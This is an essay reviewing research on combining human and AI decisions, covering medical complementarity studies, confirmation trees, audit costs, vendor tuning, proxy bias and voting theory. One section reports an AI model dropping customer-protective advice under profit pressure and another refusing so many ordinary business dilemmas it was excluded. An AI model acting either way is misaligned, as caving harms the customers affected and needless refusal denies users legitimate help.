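*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, a fairly small gap. It tended to beat people alone when they were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse in decisions than in tasks such as writing, where a person can build on the AI's output.

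Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out when a person and an AI together beat either one alone. Assuming the person changes nothing when they agree with the AI, the pair beats the AI only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct, as in Grove and Meehl's argument about experts and formulas. By the same reasoning, the pair beats the person only if more than half of the person's switches to the AI's answer are correct.

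Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against seven medical studies, in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, which comes from their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
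|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

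Doctors with AI were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone in the last three studies, the only three in which doctors alone beat the AI. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found. The three-point gain on bowel lesions is more reliable than the nine-point gain on X-rays, because it comes from over 10,000 judgements, while the X-ray gain comes from only 288 judgements by seven orthopaedists.

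Campagner and colleagues' figures suggest that doctors in the study of bleeding risk disagreed with the AI too often. The doctors kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 649 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 75 times. The researchers suspect a different problem, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Whether the AI was real or simulated may also explain part of the difference. Researchers simulated the AI's answers in five of the studies, including all four in which the combination failed. The combination succeeded in both studies that used working AI tools. Doctors may find a simulated AI's mistakes harder to recognise than a real one's, although two studies are too few to tell.

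### Asking a second person

All seven studies had doctors commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and in four of them this was not enough. The doctors still had to decide whether to trust the AI or themselves. An organisation can avoid that choice by having one person decide the case without seeing the model's answer. If the two answers match, the decision stands. If they differ, a second person who has seen neither answer decides, and the majority answer is used. At least one person has therefore reached each final decision independently. People also can't copy the model's answer, which some did to collect the bonus for independent decisions.

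Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give the arrangement its name and work out its accuracy and cost. If everyone's errors are independent, and both people are right with probability pH, the final decision is right with probability

pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH.

This formula is the same as the earlier one for advice, except that it uses the second person's accuracy instead of the first person's skill at judging the advice. If people are right 70% of the time and the model is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 84.7% of the time. A manager who treats advice as people did in the ten datasets described earlier would be right only 76.6% of the time.

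The number of human judgements needed per case is one plus the chance that the first person and the model disagree:

2 − [pH·pAI + (1 − pH)·(1 − pAI)].

In the example this comes to 1.36. A vote among people, with a third consulted only if the first two disagree, would need 2.42 judgements per case and be right 78.4% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree against advice by combining the AI's answers with judgements that people in the ten datasets had made without AI. The tree was more accurate than advised people in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons involving an AI that explained its answers. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

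The tree's advantage came from stopping people from rejecting good advice. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas advised people accepted its answer only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person sided with the first person only 47% of the time, whereas advised people rejected the AI's answer 80% of the time. An organisation that wants reviewers mainly to catch a model's mistakes could therefore be worse off with the tree.

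The choice of tie-breaker makes a large difference. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues sorted people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For people in the lowest third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice if the tie-breaker came from the top third, but about one point less accurate if the tie-breaker also came from the lowest. A hospital could have junior doctors judge first and call on specialists only when there is a disagreement.

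An organisation can also adjust the tree according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a hospital sets the model to flag scans on slight suspicion of cancer, one doctor who sees cancer will usually be enough for a positive result. If it sets the model to flag only near-certain cases, a positive result will usually take two doctors. Berger and colleagues found that, in each of the six datasets they used for this comparison, some setting of the model yielded more true positives and fewer false alarms than a three-person vote.

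In the same six datasets, which included a language model's forecasts of world events, the tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was less accurate than the model alone in all six. Under the formula, the tree can beat a model that is only slightly better than people, but only if people and the model make different mistakes. In practice, they often failed on the same cases. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy would do better to let a model like these decide. The tree suits one that also needs a person to back each decision, for legal reasons or accountability.

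Berger and colleagues used a computer to combine judgements that people had already made, so nobody in these tests knew that they were part of a tree. In a real office, the first reviewer might take less care because a colleague will settle any disagreement with the model. The second reviewer would know that every file she receives is disputed. Managers could hide which files are disputed by mixing in some on which the first reviewer and the model agreed, but this would take more of her time.

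### Reviewing 10,000 cases a year

Suppose that an organisation makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions a year, such as whether to pay a claim. It can have people review every recommendation, bring in a second person only for disagreements, or let the model decide and audit a random sample. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The model alone is right in 9,000 cases and a reviewer alone in 8,000.
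- Both are wrong in 400 cases. If their errors were independent it would be 200, but some cases are hard for everyone.
- The reviewer and the model therefore disagree in 2,200 cases. The model is right in 1,600 of these and the reviewer in 600.
- Reviewers and tie-breakers respond to disagreements at the rates that Berger and colleagues measured in the ten datasets.
- Deciding a case takes 15 minutes, with or without a recommendation.
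- The audit covers 500 cases. Each takes an hour, and the auditor always finds the right answer and corrects any mistake.

| Arrangement | Hours of human work | Model's mistakes corrected | New mistakes by people | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Review every recommendation | 2,500 | 480 | 1,056 | 1,576 |
| Second person for disagreements | 3,050 | 282 | 464 | 1,182 |
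| Audit 500 random cases | 500 | 50 | 0 | 950 |

Reviewing every recommendation takes 2,500 hours and adds a net 576 wrong decisions, because reviewers correct 480 mistakes and introduce 1,056. Approving every recommendation without reading it would therefore produce fewer mistakes than careful review. Careful review would still be worthwhile if the mistakes it corrects did, on average, at least 2.2 times as much harm as those it introduces (1,056 ÷ 480).

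Bringing in a second person only for disagreements takes more staff time than reviewing every case. Somebody first has to decide all 10,000 cases independently to find the disagreements, and the 2,200 tie-breaks take another 550 hours. A second model could make those independent decisions instead, so that people saw only the cases on which the two models differed. But models trained on similar data may share many mistakes, and people would never see those cases.

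The tree's result depends heavily on how often the second person is right. If that person were right in 80% of the disputed cases, as reviewers are across all cases, the tree would leave 840 wrong decisions, fewer than the model alone. The measured rates come from tasks in which the models were right 77% of the time, and may not hold for a better model or better reviewers.

The audit corrects only 50 mistakes directly, at ten hours of review each. Its main benefit is showing how often the model is wrong and whether that is changing. With 50 errors in 500 cases, the organisation can be fairly confident that the model's error rate is between about 7% and 13%. If it audits about 42 cases a month, it will usually find around four errors. A month with eight could be chance, but three such months in a row would be good evidence that the model has become worse.

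An audit can also show where people should step in. Suppose 1,000 of the claims come from self-employed people, and the model gets 400 of these wrong but reviewers would get 200 wrong. The sample will contain about 50 such claims with 20 errors, compared with 30 errors in the other 450, so the weakness should be easy to see. If reviewers take over these claims the next year, they will spend 250 hours on them and prevent 200 wrong decisions. Including the continuing audit, reviewers will spend 750 hours in total, and about 760 decisions will still be wrong. The organisation could instead keep reviewers on every case but block the kinds of override that do worst, as Zalando did in its experiments.

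Reviewers find mistakes faster through appeals than through random checks. If 300 people contest their decisions and the model was wrong about 100 of them, spending an hour on each appeal takes three hours per mistake corrected, compared with ten for the audit. But appeals undercount mistakes, as they would at Cigna, and nobody appeals against a decision that wrongly favours them, so the organisation still needs the random sample.

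The law may determine whether an organisation can let the model decide and audit a sample. In the EU, this counts as solely automated decision-making if the decisions have serious effects on people. The organisation would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and, in most cases, would have to provide a human reviewer for anyone who asks. A British organisation would have more freedom but would also have to offer human intervention.

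The ranking changes when people are better than the model. In the study of bowel lesions, the AI alone would have made about 2,710 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and doctors who saw its answers made about 1,980. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing every case would prevent one mistake for every 3.4 hours of work.

An organisation can find out which situation it is in by running a pilot of 500 cases. Reviewers record their answers before they see the model's, and someone then establishes the correct answer. In the claims example, reviewers would disagree with the model in about 110 of these cases and be right in 27% of those disagreements. In the bowel study, doctors' first answers were right in 58% of disagreements. The difference between these two rates is large enough to detect with 500 cases.

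## Who sets the objective in practice

A pilot can show whether reviewers or a model make fewer mistakes, but only after someone has decided what counts as a mistake. Even when people disagree about that, someone has to choose a definition before the model can run, and in practice several groups each decide part of it. A vendor trains the model, senior managers decide what to use it for, and staff follow or override its recommendations. The people affected sometimes have a say too, though often only on details.

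### What the vendor has already decided

Vendors usually tune a language model after its initial training. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the vendor trains the model to give answers like the ones they preferred. If these raters have different values, the vendor has to combine their views, much as an election does, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough scoring system, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

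Suppose a struggling company asks for advice, and the possible answers are to cut jobs, cut hours or cut nothing. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them in that order. The other 40 rank cutting hours first, cutting nothing second and cutting jobs last. Cutting jobs is preferred by 60% of raters over each alternative, so its average score is 0.6. Cutting hours is preferred by 40% over cutting jobs and by 100% over cutting nothing, so its average score is 0.7 and it comes first, although most raters would rather cut jobs.

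Many developers, however, first replace the raters' individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Cutting jobs then ranks first, because most raters prefer it to each of the two alternatives. Either rule can be defended, since one favours broad compromises and the other favours majorities. But the company asking for advice does not know which rule the vendor used.

Park, who argued that a company cannot undo its vendor's training, also tested how far a company's circumstances can change a tuned model's advice. Park calls the range of recommendations a company can obtain the model's "behavioural feasible set". Let p₀ be the probability that the model recommends an option when nobody is pressing it, and p the probability under pressure. Park measures the distance between the two as

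p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

and assumes that the vendor's tuning limits how large this distance can get. To reverse the recommendation, p has to fall below 0.5. That takes a distance of at least 0.51 if the model starts at 90%, 1.61 if it starts at 99% and 2.76 if it starts at 99.9%. A model that is nearly certain at the outset is therefore much harder to turn.

The test used 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing or stop to find the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times without pressure, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders demanding profit, bankruptcy within months, and competitors who had already taken the commercial option. A case was eligible if the model had favoured the cautious option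 without pressure, and it counted as a reversal if the model chose that option in fewer than half of its answers under pressure.

| Model | Favoured the cautious option without pressure | Reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 10 of 20 dilemmas | 20 of 30 cases (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

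Park concludes that tuning makes a model much less flexible, but the two Llama results are weak evidence for this. In nine of its ten eligible dilemmas, the untuned model had chosen the cautious option in only 50% to 62% of its answers, so a small shift counted as a reversal. In a dilemma about promotions, 26 cautious answers out of 50 became 24 under competitive pressure, which could easily be chance. On average, pressure cut the untuned model's cautious answers from 58% to 43% and the tuned model's from 92% to 82%. Both shifts are about 0.05 on Park's own distance measure. Tuning seems to have changed how cautious this model was to begin with much more than how far pressure moved it.

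The comparison between vendors is more convincing. One dilemma asked whether a company should keep renewing subscriptions automatically or let customers opt in. Without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 always recommended the opt-in. Under each of the three pressures, GPT-5 mini switched to automatic renewal in at least 94% of its answers, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

Neither of these models reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty, and a vendor has good reason to want that. Park drew the dilemmas from real cases, including the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's emissions scandal. An adviser who gave way to shareholders' demands for profit after tests revealed a serious safety problem would be a bad one, because those demands do not make the product safer. A vendor that holds firm also protects customers, who have no seat on the company's board.

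Claude Haiku 4.5's one reversal also seems sensible. It stopped recommending employee benefits for long-term contractors when the company was close to bankruptcy, which directly affects whether it can afford them. But under every pressure, the model still advised the company to drop suppliers who would not disclose their emissions. Owners could reasonably decide otherwise, and the case for the AI vendor deciding for them seems weaker here.

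The test is too limited to support Park's claim that better prompting cannot solve the problem. All four models were small, and Google's Gemini refused so many of the dilemmas that Park left it out of the main analysis. The cautious option was always B. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not suggest a third option or attach conditions. No prompt described a policy that the company had adopted after weighing the arguments.

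Park also asked the two Llama models to rank five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as where to cut costs. The untuned model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The tuned model put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Its priorities were about as uneven as the untuned model's, but in a different order. None of the prompts specified whose interests the company wanted to put first, so these rankings were the models' defaults. One sentence of instructions might change them, but a company would have to test the model to know it needed that sentence.

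Park suggests that companies may hand divisive decisions to a model because the vendor's limits rule some options out. A board split between safety and speed could accept the model's answer without either side having to give way. Park offers no evidence of how often this happens. Where it does, the company automates the decision to avoid agreeing on an objective, and so adopts the vendor's objective.

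### Senior managers and convenient proxies

Senior managers have more control when they commission a model that predicts one thing, because they can choose what it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines the best-known example of a bad choice. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a proxy for how ill the patient was.

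Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees a specialist every month and costs 8,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting to a clinic and costs 5,000. The algorithm ranks patients by predicted cost, so it will put the first patient ahead even if it predicts both costs correctly. Black patients had worse access to care, so less was spent on treating them, and at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

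The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the bias. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to how the health systems defined the problem they wanted to solve, which could be reducing spending or widening access to care. Predicted cost is a reasonable measure for an insurer that wants to know whose care will be expensive, but not for a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients.

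The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The case shows how much harm a bad proxy can do, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often organisations choose bad proxies.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that bad choices are predictable because an organisation has to pay for a better proxy, while much of the harm from a poor one falls on the people it misjudges. Managers therefore have a reason to pick whatever is cheap or easy to measure. They also have a reason to focus on errors that others will notice, such as releasing a defendant who reoffends, and to neglect less visible ones, such as jailing people who would have caused no trouble. Automation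 leaves these incentives in place and moves the discretion from the people who decide cases to the people who design or buy the system.

Their main example is a CV-screening model that Amazon trained on its past hiring records. The model put women at a disadvantage, and Amazon scrapped it after discovering this in testing. The example is good evidence that a model can pick up bias from past decisions, but weaker evidence that companies prefer to leave such problems alone.

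Cofone and Strandburg would require organisations to publish how often each kind of error occurs in each group. A model that is wrong about 10% of people overall could be wrong about 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up about a fifth of the total. Applicants could not use these figures to cheat, and competitors could not use them to copy the model. But the figures depend on how an error is defined. If the health systems had counted errors in predicting cost, they would have reported that the algorithm worked equally well for everyone. Somebody outside the organisation must therefore be able to request error rates measured against patients' health needs.

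### Staff who apply the objective

The staff who handle individual cases can change an objective without anyone announcing it. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes strategic decision-makers, who choose the model and the aims it serves, from practical decision-makers, who decide each case. In its example of an employment service, a ministry picks a model that recommends who should get training, perhaps giving some weight to reducing unemployment among women. Caseworkers across the country then accept or change the recommendations.

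If caseworkers can override recommendations without limit, the ministry has no control over which aims the service pursues. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that even with a small allowance for overrides, the ministry can choose the wrong model if it ignores what caseworkers would do. They suggest choosing the model that performs best under the most damaging overrides the rules allow.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran simulations, using data on Boston house prices instead of data on job seekers. A classifier had to predict which areas had above-average prices while giving set weights to two fairness aims. Many other weights would have produced the same decisions in at least 99% of cases. They infer that staff who change only 1% of decisions can obscure the aims set by their superiors. The result could equally mean that the weights hardly affected the decisions in this dataset, leaving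 little for staff to undo.

In another of their simulations, they corrected randomly chosen decisions to match the recorded outcomes. The fairness measures tended to get worse, because the records reflected past inequality. A caseworker can therefore be right about each person's prospects and still work against a policy meant to change them.

Staff can also miss a shared goal because each sees only some of the organisation's decisions. Suppose the ministry wants women and men to have the same chance of training. The northern office has 80 women and 20 men applying for 20 places, and the southern office has 20 women and 80 men applying for 50 places. Each office accepts women and men at the same rate, so the north trains 16 women and 4 men, and the south trains 10 women and 40 men. Nationally, 26 of 100 women get a place, compared with 44 of 100 men. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend showing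 staff running totals for the whole organisation, which would reveal the gap. Their simulation of separate offices adds little support, because most of the differences were small compared with the margins of error and the classifiers were right only about half the time.

Overrides can also repair a bad objective. A nurse who adds a very sick patient with a low predicted cost to the list for extra help is correcting for the model's use of cost as a proxy for sickness. But a car-parts manager who leaves out stock to please a shop owner is putting the owner's aim ahead of the company's. Senior managers can often tell these cases apart by reading the reasons staff give and looking for patterns. If nurses keep adding the same kind of patient, the managers should change what the model predicts.

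### The people affected

Job seekers and patients usually have much less influence than any of these groups. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviews 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and includes interviews with 12 of the researchers. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. Projects that do not claim to be participatory probably give people less influence.

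A food donation service went further in a project called *WeBuildAI*. The service has to choose which organisation receives each donation, and because the nearest one may not be the one that needs it most, it has to trade efficiency against fairness. Twenty-three people, drawn from donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's employees, helped researchers build models of their own views about who should come first. The models then voted on each donation on their behalf, so they didn't have to vote several times a day. Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved procedural fairness.

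This is encouraging, but people can feel well represented by a system that sends food to the wrong places. An organisation copying the idea should therefore also track where the food goes. Somebody must also decide how much each group's votes count, because if every person has one vote, eight recipients will outvote three employees.

*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises the more basic objection that collecting and combining individual preferences can hold back social justice. Its example is the assignment of students to schools. For instance, parents who rank five poor schools have no way to say that they want the city to improve one of them. A panel that meets and talks can propose an option that isn't on the list.

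### Choosing a method

An organisation can let whoever is accountable for a decision set the objective for it. This is quick and makes it clear who is responsible if the decision goes wrong. It works well when that person has a recognised right to choose and bears some of the consequences of choosing badly. It works less well when the consequences fall on outsiders, as Cofone and Strandburg would expect, or when the person names two aims without saying which takes priority.

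Publishing a formula's weights lets people challenge them, but people also need a forecast of who will gain and who will lose, as England's exam grades showed. If applicants could use the exact formula to cheat, the organisation can give it to a regulator and publish only the forecast.

Fixed limits that leave room for discretion are often easier to agree on than weights. The food service could require that no delivery take more than 40 minutes and that every recipient get something each month, then leave the rest to its dispatchers. People with different values can accept both limits, and an auditor can easily check them. But these limits do not distinguish a 39-minute delivery from a five-minute one, so the dispatchers' own preferences still decide most donations.

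A panel of people affected can set the limits or the weights, and its members may know about harms that managers have missed. The panel needs time and good forecasts, and the organisation needs to say clearly beforehand whether it will follow the panel's advice. Members may not be typical of the people they speak for. If they still disagree after discussion, they will probably have to vote.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

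A well-known difficulty with voting is that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three board members of the food service rank a hostel, a school and a clinic as possible recipients. One ranks them hostel, school, clinic; another school, clinic, hostel; and the third clinic, hostel, school. Two members prefer the hostel to the school, two prefer the school to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the hostel. Whichever recipient the board picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

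The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such difficulties when there are at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions that he wanted a rule to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
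- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No rule meets all five. This does not mean that groups can never make consistent choices, because many sets of preferences cause no trouble.

Majority voting works when the options lie along a single scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose five directors have to set the weight on revenue in a pricing tool, and their favourite values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle value, 0.3, beats any other in a straight vote. The director who wants 0.9 gains nothing by demanding 5, since the middle value stays at 0.3. If the board took the average instead, that demand would raise the weight from 0.42 to 1.24. A vote therefore suits a single trade-off between two aims, such as profit and jobs. With three aims there are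 two weights to set, and majority voting can again produce cycles.

Organisations can also drop one of Arrow's conditions. The Borda count drops the last one, so in the raters' example cutting hours beat cutting jobs only because cutting nothing was also on the list. Voters can exploit this by ranking a strong rival last even if they don't think it is the worst option. Organisations can instead ask people to grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and then compare the middle grades. This meets all the conditions in a form adapted to grades, but it requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "good".

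The theorem also does not stop a planner from comparing how much people stand to gain or lose. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using such comparisons, though Arrow thought them meaningless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If a donation could either spare a hostel's residents a night without food or save a school a little money, few people would refuse to compare the two benefits.

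The condition that no one person always prevails is also a value judgement, so the theorem is no argument against letting a company's owner set its objective alone. The theorem matters more to an organisation that has promised people a fair vote on several options, because the procedure can then decide the result. If the food service's board votes on two recipients and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can make any of the three win by choosing the first pair. The board should therefore agree on the order, or on a different rule, before anyone knows how the members will vote.
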